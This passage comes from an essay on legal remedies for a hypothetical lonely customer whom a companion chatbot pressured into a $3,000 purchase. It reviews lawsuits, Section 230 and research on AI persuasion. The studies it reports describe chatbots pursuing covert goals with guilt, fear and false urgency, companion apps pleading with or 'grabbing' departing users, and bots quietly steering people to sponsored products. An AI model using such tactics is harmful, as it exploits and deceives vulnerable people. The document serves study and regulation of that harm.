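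Garcia, Kentucky, Florida and the eight states all rely on consumer-protection law, and Garcia and Florida add claims of negligence and defective design. Ruth's only clear loss is money, and negligence law usually does not compensate a customer for a purely financial loss caused by a seller. Product-defect law mainly covers injuries and damage to property other than the product. Negligence and defect claims might be available if the chatbot had worsened her health by cutting her off from her family. For the $3,000 alone, she would do better with a consumer statute or a claim to undo the contract.

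The lawsuits could still help her indirectly. States can demand internal documents, including test results and instructions to the model, that a single customer could hardly afford to fight for. If such documents became public and showed that a company knew its chatbot's affectionate language increased sales, a claimant in Australia could use them to prove that knowledge, and an American regulator could use them to show how the practice worked.

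### Section 230

Social networks have defeated many lawsuits using Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996. It stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user posts lies about someone, that person can usually sue the user but not the network.

Section 230 is a difficult defence for a chatbot company to use because no other person wrote the chatbot's reply. Under the statute, anyone responsible even "in part" for creating or developing information counts as its provider. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that AI-generated content might fall outside the protection for this reason. His remark, made in a case about YouTube's recommendations, is not binding. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Judge Conway to dismiss Garcia's case, so her ruling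 does not settle the question.

The company's best reply is that a model builds its answers from other people's writing and from whatever the user types. This argument has some force when a user asks a chatbot to summarize a web page that turns out to be false, but much less when the complaint is about the chatbot's own behavior, such as a tendency to flatter people or plead with them.

Courts have drawn a similar distinction for older apps. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed, which they said had encouraged their sons to drive at over 100 miles an hour before a fatal crash. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not bar the claim, because it concerned Snap's own design rather than anything a user had posted. Florida's allegations about memory, flattery and imitated emotion also target product design.

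Ruth's company would probably fail with this defence. It supplied the model, the memory and the instruction to raise sales, and nobody else contributed the warning about forgetting. It would have a better argument if the chatbot had displayed a cruise company's advertisement unchanged. If the model had rewritten that advertisement to play on her loneliness, Ruth's company would have helped create the pitch and should lose the protection for the part it added.

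### The FTC's inquiry into companions

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions, particularly for children and teenagers. The companies included Character Technologies, OpenAI, Meta, Snap and xAI. The agency asked how they make money from engagement, design and approve characters, and test for harm before and after release.

The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Such studies can take years, as when it sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. The FTC can choose to bring a case based on what it learns.

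The question about making money is the most relevant one for Ruth. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a companion's warmth just makes the app pleasant or whether the company has measured how much more an attached user will spend. A company that ran that test would have the results on file, as Credit Karma did for its experiments with "pre-approved". If the FTC found them, it would have evidence about adult customers too, even though it began by asking about children.

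## Experiments on whether tailoring a message makes it more persuasive

Outsiders rarely see the tests that companies run on their own customers, but researchers have published experiments on whether tailoring works. The results matter to Ruth because the company could argue that she would have bought the plan even if it had ignored its stored memories and given her the same pitch as everyone else.

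Researchers can best isolate the effect of tailoring by giving one model the same task with and without information about the reader, then comparing the results. Many experiments make other comparisons. Comparing a tailored AI message with one written by a human mixes the effect of tailoring with the effect of using AI. If the comparison message was written for a very different reader, the tailored message may be more persuasive only because the other one fits so badly.

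### Early experiments on personality and politics

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven small studies, with 1,788 people in total, in which versions of ChatGPT and its predecessor GPT-3 wrote messages for different personalities and political outlooks. Most of the studies tested whether people preferred the message that matched them, for example whether extraverts liked an iPhone ad written for extraverts. Of 33 effects, 30 went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would seldom produce an effect that large. Telling people that an AI had written the ads for particular personalities made no detectable difference.

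The last of the seven studies directly compared tailored ads with generic ones. The researchers knew the personalities of 297 people from earlier surveys, and ChatGPT wrote each of them an ad for a weekend in Rome, tailored to their most pronounced trait. People who saw their tailored ad first said they would pay $117 more for the trip than people who saw a generic ad first. For a pair of Nike sneakers, the gap was about $5 and not statistically significant. Nobody paid for anything, and a slider that goes up to $2,000 is a weak guide to what someone would really spend.

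Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no sign that tailoring political arguments makes them more persuasive. They recruited 8,587 Americans, most of whom read one argument of about 200 words by GPT-4. The model tailored some of the arguments using between one and nine facts about the reader, such as age, religion and party. Untailored arguments moved opinion by 6.20 percentage points and tailored ones by 4.83, compared with people who read nothing. That difference was not statistically significant, so the study does not show that tailoring backfires. Giving the model more facts did not make its arguments more persuasive.

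One result in that study is more relevant to Ruth. People aged 46 or over responded more to the tailored arguments than younger people did. This could mean that tailoring works better on older readers, or that older readers responded more to GPT-4's arguments whether or not they were tailored.

Teeny and Matz warned against treating the result as proof that AI cannot improve personalized persuasion. Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024). They had tested one model with one way of prompting it, and thought their result might be a lower bound. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues got a similar result in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025). In two studies on controversial American issues, neither customized nor interactive messages clearly beat a generic one.

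### What the 81.2% figure compares

The most often quoted number comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They put 900 people into 600 short online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person debated either another human or GPT-4. The researchers gave some opponents six facts about the person they were debating: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

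Compared with debating a human who had no personal data, debating GPT-4 with personal data raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81.2%. This figure combines the effects of replacing the human with GPT-4 and giving GPT-4 the data. GPT-4 without the data raised the odds by 21.9%, and humans with the data lowered them by 15.7%, but neither change was statistically significant.

Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates the effect of tailoring. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives about 1.49, in line with the published estimate that the data raised the odds by 48.7%. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, runs from a 2.9% fall to a 127.6% rise. The original article called this difference significant, but Salvi and his co-authors reported a calculation error in an *Author Correction* (2026) published in September. They now accept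 that this comparison cannot establish that personalization gave GPT-4 an extra advantage.

Other papers can make the result look like a measurement of tailoring. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* reports that GPT-4 with access to personal information produced the 81.2% increase, but doesn't name the comparison group. An earlier figure, 81.7%, also circulates. It comes from *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, a working paper by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) that had 820 participants.

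An 81.2% rise in the odds is also much smaller than an 81.2-point rise in the chance of persuading someone. The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Suppose 20% of people would end a debate with an uninformed human agreeing with their opponent:

- The starting odds are 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25.
- GPT-4 with personal data multiplies them by 1.812, which gives 0.453.
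- The new probability is 0.453 ÷ 1.453, or about 31%.

The gain is 11 percentage points. From a baseline of 50%, the same odds ratio would give 64%, a gain of 14 points. For the comparison that isolates tailoring, suppose GPT-4 without the data would get 20% of people to agree. With the data it would get about 27%, with a confidence interval from just under 20% to 36%, so tailoring may have had no effect or a large one.

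### Facts beat profiles in the largest experiment

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had enough participants to detect much smaller effects. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, typically for about nine minutes. They rated their opinions on a 100-point scale before and after.

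The researchers tailored the conversations by putting the person's opinion and reasons for it into the prompt, by training models on conversations that included personal data, or by using a reward model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. On average, tailoring added 0.43 percentage points to the persuasive effect (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no single method added more than one point.

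The table compares tailoring with the other changes they tested. The starting effects come from a later manuscript by Hackenburg and colleagues.

| Change | Effect without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Tailoring to the person | 8.5 pp | 0.43 pp |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 8.34 pp | 2.3 pp, to 10.60 pp |
| Reward model that picks persuasive replies, open models | 7.3 pp | 2.32 pp |
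| The same reward model, commercial models | 9.8 pp | 0.63 pp |
| Conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message | 6.1 pp | 2.94 pp |

Tailoring made the models about 5% more persuasive, while instructing them to use facts made them 27% more persuasive. Training for persuasion also did more than tailoring, but mainly in open models, whose weights anyone can download. In commercial models, it did hardly more than tailoring. Training open models to imitate successful conversations had no significant effect, but using a reward model made one small open model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. A seller can therefore get a very persuasive chatbot without using a leading laboratory's model.

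These figures are average movements on a scale, not percentages of people who changed their minds. The average gain would be 0.43 points if tailoring moved one person in a hundred by 43 points and didn't move the other 99 at all. A small average effect is therefore compatible with a large effect on a few people, possibly including Ruth.

The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than ten, of which 78% were accurate. That is more than nine inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about two.

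The evidence suggests that the number of claims the models made contributed more to their persuasiveness than lying did. Once Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for how many claims a model made, they found no evidence that inaccurate ones made it more persuasive. They also told one model to use fabricated information, and it did not become significantly more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The most likely explanation for the inaccurate claims is that a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of true ones.

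### Newer experiments on ads, donations and advice

Advertising is closer to Ruth's case than politics is. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, December 2025) reports an experiment in which 400 people rated one-line ads for an invented phone. GPT-3.5 had written some of the ads for people high in openness, who like new ideas, and others for people high in neuroticism, who worry more. People high in openness gave the ad aimed at them 4.14 out of 5 for purchase intention, while other readers gave it 3.69. People high in neuroticism gave the ad aimed at them 3.77, while other readers gave it 4.15, though this second difference was not significant.

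The experiment had no untailored ad, so it can't show that tailoring beats a good generic pitch. Its result on anxious readers is still interesting because Ruth's chatbot played on a fear. An ad that touches on a worry may put a worried person off. But this may not apply to a warning that a companion may forget you, which is very different from a line about a phone.

In a second experiment, Meguellati and colleagues dropped tailoring and asked 800 people to choose between ads written by AI and ads written by humans, all of which used general techniques such as expert authority. Participants preferred the AI ad 59% of the time. The AI's advantage disappeared for ads that relied on scarcity, and participants' comments suggested that they distrusted urgency whether AI or a human had written the ad.

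*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested tailored charity appeals with real money in two experiments with 1,300 Americans in total. Each person saw six appeals and could divide a ten-cent bonus among them or keep it. Some appeals were generic, some matched the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some matched the opposite kind of reader. In the first experiment, matched appeals did not raise significantly more than generic ones. In the second, matched appeals received 13.7% of the bonus on average and generic ones 11.1%, a difference of about a quarter of a cent.

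That gain is an average over AI-written and human-written appeals. The AI appeals were the same in both experiments, but in the second the human writers wrote for people like themselves and competed for a cash prize. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain came from the AI's tailoring. People did not rate the AI's matched appeals as more persuasive than its generic ones in either experiment.

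The result was even less favorable to tailoring when the advice was on an unfamiliar subject. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in the UK whether a fictional city should approve a flood-protection budget that experts recommended. An assistant based on GPT-5.4 then argued against the experts, using the same arguments for everyone. For some people it explained those arguments through their job, studies or hobbies, and for some it added praise and emojis.

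Tailoring alone made the assistant less persuasive, by about seven points on a 100-point scale of confidence in the experts. Warmth alone had the same effect. An assistant that combined tailoring and warmth was about as persuasive as one with neither. Tailoring did not detectably change people's trust in the assistant or their final decisions. In every group, more than half of those who had first approved the budget later rejected it.

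The tailored assistant told people it was tailoring its answers, with phrases such as "Let me explain it based on your background", and its answers were about 21 words longer. People may have noticed the tailoring and disliked it, or the extra words may have weakened the arguments. The result is weaker evidence about hidden tailoring, which is what Ruth faced.

Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested hidden tailoring in *Sensed but Not Told*, but with only 24 people. Participants wore a virtual-reality headset and had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received their heart rate and pupil size. Participants learned about the sensing halfway through the session. Before then, they rated the chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness when it had the data and 2.33 when it did not.

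Over the whole session, opinions moved towards the chatbot in 53% of conversations when it had heartbeat data and 26% when it didn't, so the probability roughly doubled (the odds ratio was 3.20). The chatbot with the data also had extra instructions to work out the person's state and adapt its tone. In a pilot, judges saw the replies adapt to emotion in nearly every case when the model had both the data and the instructions, but in 15% of cases when it had only the instructions. The main experiment didn't test how persuasive the chatbot was with the instructions alone, so it is unknown how much the heartbeat data added.

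### Experiments with real customers

Field experiments measure what people do with their own money, but the large ones rarely isolate the effect of tailoring. In *Agentic Personalisation of Cross-Channel Marketing Experiences* (2025), software chose the content, timing and frequency of an app's messages for each user in a three-week trial with 6.4 million people. Conversions, meaning users who took the step the company wanted, rose by less than 0.5%. The treated users received these messages in addition to the standard ones everyone got, so part of the gain may have come from sending more messages.

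A gain that small can still be profitable, because software tailors each message for almost nothing. A company that sells 5,000 lifetime plans would sell 20 more with a 0.4% increase, which would bring in another $60,000.

*Using item recommendations and LLMs in marketing email titles* (2025) describes a trial by Mercari, a Japanese marketplace app, on more than a million people who had stopped using the app. Half received emails with titles written by a language model, and half got titles from a fixed template. Both groups' emails included product recommendations chosen for them, so the trial compared two ways of wording a personalized email.

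*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) covers field experiments in online retail, including one on marketing messages sent to customers' phones. Generative AI raised sales by 7.5% among customers with few past purchases and had no significant effect on frequent buyers. If the gain came from detailed knowledge of each customer, it would probably have been larger among frequent buyers, whom the retailer knew best. But frequent buyers may also have already been buying nearly as much as they wanted.

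### Why the results conflict

The results conflict less than the headlines suggest. The corrected results of the debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues are compatible with either a large benefit from tailoring or none, so they don't contradict the small average gain found in a much bigger experiment. Some other positive findings came from experiments with no untailored group. Yazan and colleagues describe three experiments by Lin and co-authors in which chatbots adapted political arguments to people's stated preferences, and a later analysis ranked personalization as the most effective strategy. A fourth experiment added a group without personalization and found no significant difference.

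Tailoring has less room to improve a generic message that is already good, and a language model can write a good one for almost anyone. The product may also limit what tailoring can do. An ad for a weekend in Rome can feature museums for one person and nightlife for another, but a sneaker has fewer features to match to a person's interests. An AI companion that has exchanged messages with someone for six months has a great deal of information about that person to use in tailoring.

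Teeny and Matz argue that demographic facts are often a poor basis for tailoring, because many people don't think of themselves mainly in terms of their age or job, and that personality and moral values should work better. The success with the Rome trip fits that argument, but the failure with the sneakers doesn't. Tailoring also depends on accurate data. In the first donation experiment, appeals aimed at the wrong sort of reader raised less money. Most of these studies took their profiles from people's own survey answers, while a seller often has to guess. Zaman and Garimella's results suggest that a company's software might mistake Ruth for a woman of 35, in which case a generic pitch could work better.

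Experiments also tend to find that tailoring changes people's stated opinions more than what they pay. In the studies by Matz and colleagues, it raised people's ratings of an ad more reliably than the price they said they would pay for the product.

A chatbot without a profile still tailors its messages, in the ordinary sense of the word, because it responds to the person's objections. Hackenburg and colleagues measured the extra value of knowing more about someone at the start. Part of the advantage that conversation had over a single message may also come from adapting to the person. If Ruth's company removed her stored memories from the sales prompt, its chatbot could still detect within a few minutes that she was lonely.

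### What none of these experiments tested

None of these experiments tested a chatbot that tried to sell something to people who had been talking to it for months. Even the Google DeepMind study of relationship advice lasted only five days, and nothing was for sale. The effect of an unfamiliar chatbot with six facts about a user is a poor estimate of the effect of a companion chatbot that the user has told about their fears.

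The stakes were also very small. In the donation experiments a person could lose ten cents, while Ruth lost $3,000. Most participants were much younger than she is. In the studies of ads, donations and advice that report an average age, it falls between the early thirties and the late forties. None of the studies selected people because they were lonely or depended on a chatbot.

The models tested are also old. Hackenburg and Margetts generated their messages in July 2023, and the newest models in the largest experiment date from spring 2025. Current models may be better at working out which facts about a person matter and using them without sounding odd, so tailoring may be more persuasive now. However, the disappointing result with GPT-5.4 suggests that a newer model doesn't guarantee this.

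### Which legal theory the numbers favour

On present evidence, deception law addresses more of what makes AI persuasive than a rule against tailoring would. A company that trains or instructs its chatbot to be as persuasive as possible will probably get one that makes many factual claims, some of them false. A regulator can check those claims against the product without working out what information the model had about the customer.

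The finding that false claims persuaded people no better than true ones shouldn't help the company, because the false claims still persuaded people. The company could better argue that many errors are trivial, since deception law covers only those likely to affect the customer's decision. The political results also may not carry over to sales. An argument about immigration can draw on far more facts than a pitch for a subscription, which has a price, a list of features and a few terms. A sales chatbot told to use as many facts as possible might soon repeat itself or make things up.

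A rule that banned only the use of personal data in sales pitches would have a smaller effect on one-off messages. The company could give Ruth and the student the same script and, on average, be almost as persuasive. Laws against the pressure itself, such as the European rules on aggressive practices or Washington's list for minors, would still apply to that script.

Limits on tailoring may still be worth having for people like Ruth, because an average can hide severe effects on a few people. Nobody has measured how much six months of stored memories add to a message's persuasiveness. The stored data would also be evidence of what the company knew, even if a generic warning had frightened her just as much.

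Ruth doesn't need to prove that tailoring works if the warning about forgetting was false. If the warning was true, she has to show that the chatbot pressured her. The experiments on tailoring provide little evidence about that, because most had the model argue for a position or describe a product, and none had it threaten to take away something the person loved.

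## Evidence on manipulative tactics, spending and vulnerable users

Other researchers have tested chatbots that use guilt, fear and pleas not to leave. Their results matter more legally than those on tailoring, because most of the rules Ruth could use are about exploiting a weakness. Her lawyer would want to know whether chatbots use such tactics without being told to, and whether the tactics get people like her to spend money.

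### A model with a covert goal

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the largest study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, which included nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. About a third talked to a version of Gemini 3 Pro that had a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. Another third talked to a version that had a covert goal and no instruction to manipulate, but was told not to deceive anyone. The rest read information cards.

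The second version is the closest to Ruth's chatbot. In the policy conversations, the researchers had another model check each reply for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the instructions called for manipulation and in 8.8% when the model had only a covert goal. A company that gives its model a sales target should therefore expect some manipulation even if it never asks for any. Both figures are rough, because the checking model did well on clear examples but was right only 57% of the time on a set of mostly borderline ones.

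The conversations covered public policy, investments and health supplements. Afterwards, people could donate part of a bonus of about $3 to a campaign group, give up part of a bonus for a trial of a supplement, or invest an extra dollar in the mix of funds they had just chosen. The table gives odds ratios relative to the cards, with 95% confidence intervals. A ratio of 1 means that the model did no better than the cards.

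| Outcome | Instructions to the model | Finance | Policy | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the model's side | Manipulate | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) |
| Switched to the model's side | Covert goal only | 3.05 (2.33–3.98) | 1.83 (1.43–2.35) | 0.79 (0.62–1.02) |
| Already agreed, and moved further | Manipulate | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) |
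| Already agreed, and moved further | Covert goal only | 3.53 (2.71–4.61) | 1.39 (1.12–1.73) | 0.73 (0.58–0.93) |
| Put up money | Manipulate | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |
| Put up money | Covert goal only | 1.38 (1.16–1.63) | 1.25 (0.98–1.58) | 1.02 (0.77–1.36) |

Only the finance experiments show a clear effect on money. About 52% of people who read the cards invested the extra dollar, compared with 60% of those who talked to the model with only a covert goal and 62% of those who talked to the manipulative one. This is hard to call harm, because the dollar would double if the chosen funds did well and shrink to 50 cents if they did badly, so investing it was arguably a good bet. People were also investing in their own final choice of funds, whichever fund the model had promoted.

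Using more manipulative tactics did not reliably make models more persuasive. In the policy experiments, when models were instructed to manipulate, the share of replies with manipulative tactics more than tripled, but opinions and donations did not differ significantly. In the health experiments, the instruction did help, and more people switched sides. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of opinion, while blaming an out-group and casting doubt on other sources of information were associated with more. These are only correlations, and a model may appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting.

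The cards used for comparison were also one-sided, so the experiments measured what a one-sided chatbot adds to one-sided reading. Nobody talked to a model that gave balanced advice, so the results can't separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of being able to ask questions. The cards were also less effective on some topics. Among people who already leaned the way the cards argued, the cards strengthened that preference for 58% on supplements but only 17% on investments, which helps explain why the model looks so powerful in finance.

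### Chatbots that sell

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) used a better control. The researchers asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book using either a search engine or a chatbot running one of five leading models. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% of people chose one, not significantly more than the 22.4% who did so with the search engine. When the researchers told the chatbot to push sponsored books, 61.2% chose one.

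The two chatbots differed only in that instruction, which added 34 percentage points. This suggests that a company's instruction to raise sales can change what customers choose, which is useful to a regulator building a case on such an instruction.

The chatbots could usually promote the sponsored books without lying. They praised those books and connected them to the reader's interests, while attaching warnings to the other books or describing them flatly in a sentence or two. Readers were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot described the alternatives this way. Ruth's chatbot could do the same by describing the lifetime plan warmly and barely mentioning that she could stay on the monthly one. A regulator could call that deception by selective presentation, but would have to compare what the chatbot said about each option, because every sentence might be true.

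Disclosure did not significantly reduce the share of people who chose a sponsored book. When the researchers warned people that the chatbot would promote some books and labelled those books "Sponsored", 55.5% still chose one. When they told the chatbot to hide its intentions, the share fell to 40.7%, but only about 15% of people noticed any bias.

However, the chatbots changed which book people chose without making them value it more. The book was free, and the researchers offered each person a dollar to give it up. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. In the groups where the chatbot pushed sponsored books, the share fell by about 5 points after the researchers explained what had happened. A reader steered to a randomly sponsored novel may have enjoyed it as much as another one, so the experiment is weak evidence that such steering leaves people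 worse off.

According to *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, a chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before they bought raised an online retailer's sales by 16.3% compared with offering no service, and did about as well as human staff. A company accused of manipulation could fairly point out that a chatbot can increase sales substantially by being helpful.

### Companion apps at the moment of goodbye

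The evidence on companion apps is closer to Ruth's situation. De Freitas and colleagues sent 1,200 goodbyes to six popular apps, 200 to each, after a few messages of small talk. The apps' replies were real, but GPT-4o wrote the user's side of the conversations, including what the abstract calls "real farewells". Flourish, a wellness app, never tried to manipulate the user. The other five apps did so in 37.4% of their replies, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz, with Replika at 31%.

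The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In other replies, the app said it needed the user, offered a secret or a selfie as a reason to stay, or role-played grabbing the user by the arm. The conversations were new and short, so the apps had almost no information about the user to tailor these replies to. Regulators could therefore repeat the audit at low cost with test accounts.

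The audit can't establish that the companies planned these replies, and De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether they came from company instructions, training or something else. Some of the apps also host many characters, including user-created ones, and a character written as a jealous boyfriend may well plead with users. But Flourish's record suggests that a company can avoid the problem if it wants to, and the published results make it harder for the others to claim they could not have known.

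Three experiments with more than 3,300 American adults tested whether the tactics work. In the first, 1,161 people chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. On average, they sent 0.23 more messages after a neutral reply and 3.60 more after "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing". The increase was more than 14 times the neutral figure, in line with the paper's headline figure of up to 14 times as much engagement, and amounted to about 82 seconds.

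The plea closest to the one Ruth heard was much less effective. "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" led to 0.93 more messages, the smallest increase of the five tactics. People stayed out of curiosity or to object, and enjoyment had no detectable role. In a sample of those who replied, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely. Guilt had no detectable effect either. De Freitas and colleagues had thought this likely, since people seldom feel guilty towards someone they have just met. Ruth has known her chatbot for six months, so guilt might work better on her.

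In the second experiment, the curiosity line worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. A company evidently doesn't need a long relationship with a user to delay a goodbye, but we can't infer much from such short conversations about the effect after six months.

In the third experiment, 1,137 people read a single goodbye and the companion's reply, then rated how they would react. On a 100-point scale, their intention to stop using the app averaged 46 after a neutral reply and 43 after the curiosity line, which was not a significant difference. It averaged 70 after the plea of need and 74 after the companion grabbed the user's arm. Customers may therefore quit an app over needy or controlling language but accept the tactic that keeps them longest. Washington's list for minors likewise mentions distress, guilt and abandonment at the moment of leaving but not curiosity, so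 the state would have to argue that the curiosity line discourages breaks.

None of these experiments measured purchases, and 82 seconds of conversation doesn't show that the same tactics would produce a $3,000 sale. If a user only kept talking, a court would have no contract or gift to set aside for undue influence. The evidence is more relevant under European consumer law, because the Commission's guidance treats staying on a service as a decision that the law protects.

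### Whether models persuade better than people

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found no significant difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans. It combined seven studies with 17,422 participants. Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference as a fraction of the standard deviation in people's responses, was 0.02 in the models' favour, with a confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093. Any average advantage for the models was therefore probably less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

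The seven studies behind this average vary widely in their results, and there are too few of them to explain the differences reliably. Hölbling and colleagues searched for studies up to May 2025, and the models tested ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all much less capable than today's. The participants came from online panels, mostly in the United States. Only one study used personalized messages, and none involved selling anything. Akbulut and colleagues cite work in which models outperformed paid human persuaders and political consultants, so the average may already be out of date.

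A chatbot only as persuasive as Paul could exploit Ruth as he could, though, and the company can give one to every customer at little cost. The courts developed the doctrine of undue influence for cases involving people like Osborn, who simply did a lonely man's shopping and had tea with him. Scale and patience are better reasons to worry about AI persuasion than superhuman skill, and the existing tests can deal with each sale without assuming such skill.

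### Older, lonely and attached users

There is little research on older people. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, tested 74 people aged 65 to 83 and 56 students in Japan. Each person judged two versions of the trolley problem, which asks whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and then read an argument from ChatGPT for the opposite answer. In the version where someone pulls a switch, 39% of the older people and 23% of the students changed their answer. In the version where someone pushes a man off a footbridge, the figures were 41% and 32%. Across both versions, the difference between the age groups was not statistically significant.

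In the footbridge version, older people who changed sides scored lower on nine of ten cognitive tests. There was no such link in the switch version or among the students. A lawyer for a customer with failing memory might cite this result, but none of the participants had a history of dementia. Only nine of the 74 older people had ever used a language model, so they may have been reacting to its novelty, whereas Ruth has used her chatbot for months. ChatGPT also gave them reasons rather than emotional appeals, and changing one's mind after hearing reasons is not a weakness.

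Studies of lonely users have mostly measured their wellbeing. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to either chat with Replika or do an activity without AI for three weeks, and tested whether lonely people were more affected. It measured social health and relationships, not spending. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes what appears to be the same trial, with 183 participants, and reports that word games were more habit-forming than the companion four weeks later. This finding is a reason not to assume that every companion user becomes dependent.

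*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) reports a small experiment in which 22 people texted for a week with two partners, one human and one a model posing as human. Both partners used trust-building methods from romance scams, and on the last day each asked the participant to install a harmless app. The model persuaded about ten people (46%) and the human about four (18%). Participants also reported more emotional trust in the model than in the human.

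The sequence resembles Ruth's, in which the sale came after months of friendship. But Ruth knew she was talking to a machine, and the app cost the participants nothing. The two partners also recommended different apps, and nobody received the request on the first day, so the experiment can't show how much the week of friendship helped. The same researchers interviewed 34 people who worked in romance scams in 2024 and 2025. All of them reported using AI every day, but the scammers left the final request for money to their most skilled human staff.

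Evidence on long relationships with AI companions comes mostly from users' own accounts. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) quotes a Replika user who worried about what would happen to the companion if the user could no longer talk to it. The paper suggests, as hypotheses for others to test, that companions may cause harm by making people feel protective of them or by never giving the relationship a natural end.

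### What is missing for a claim like Ruth's

The most useful experiment would recruit people who had talked to an AI companion for months and offer them all the same expensive plan. Half, chosen at random, would also hear that the companion might forget them if they didn't buy it. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, and university researchers would struggle to get permission for it. Akbulut and colleagues kept the stakes in their study below the "significant harm" threshold in the EU's AI Act because they considered it unethical to cause participants real harm. A company that sells AI companions could run the test as an ordinary comparison of two sales pitches.

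This gap matters less to Ruth than to a regulator. A court hearing her undue influence claim would look at her messages, her finances and her reliance on the chatbot, as the court in *Odorizzi* looked at one exhausted teacher. She would not need to prove how lonely people behave on average. A European regulator would have to argue that the pitch was likely to sway the average member of a vulnerable group, and its experts would be extrapolating from study participants in their forties who had chatted for 15 minutes.

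In the United States, the company could also cite the published finding that most people who answered a manipulative goodbye insisted on leaving, and argue that Ruth could reasonably have avoided the loss by doing the same. The FTC's best answer would be that those people had nothing to lose by leaving, whereas Ruth believed she might lose a companion who remembered her.

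## Proving that the influence caused the decision, and what a court can order

The company's simplest defence is that Ruth would have bought the lifetime plan anyway. Nobody can test this by rerunning the evening without the warning about forgetting. How much the defence helps the company depends on the law she sues under, because under some rules it matters little what she would otherwise have done.

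### How strong the causal link has to be

Ruth has to prove the least if she relies on presumed undue influence. The Privy Council's *Della Vallery Nolan nee Jude and another (Respondents) v Vandyke Jude (Appellant)* (2024) restates the English rule in a dispute over land that a father in St Lucia transferred to his son. Once the presumption arises, the party defending the transaction must show that the claimant exercised "free and independent judgment". On that wording, the company loses if the evidence leaves the judge unsure why Ruth bought the plan.

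The Privy Council also describes actual and presumed undue influence as two ways of proving the same thing. So if a court found $3,000 too small to call for an explanation, Ruth could still try to prove the influence directly from the transcript.

If she relies on direct proof, she must show that the influence brought about the purchase, but not that she would have refused without it. The Court of Appeal held this in *UCB v Williams* (2002, available on BAILII). Mrs Williams had signed a charge over her home to secure the debts of her husband's partnership. He led her to believe that this was only a change of bank and did not increase her risk, when the firm's borrowing was rising to £700,000. The trial judge found that he had deceived her but that she would have signed anyway, so she lost at trial.

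The Court of Appeal held that the second finding was irrelevant. Lord Justice Jonathan Parker reasoned that the fraud had deprived Mrs Williams of the chance to make a free and informed choice, and that her husband could not rely on proof of what she would have chosen. He thought an earlier case suggesting otherwise was inconsistent with the House of Lords' later statement that a victim of actual undue influence can undo the transaction "as of right".

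Courts take the same approach to threats of violence. In *Barton v Armstrong* (1973), a company director signed a deed buying out a colleague who had threatened to have him killed. The Privy Council let him undo the deed because the threats were one of his reasons for signing, even though he may also have had good business reasons. Lord Cross said courts do not weigh contributing causes against each other.

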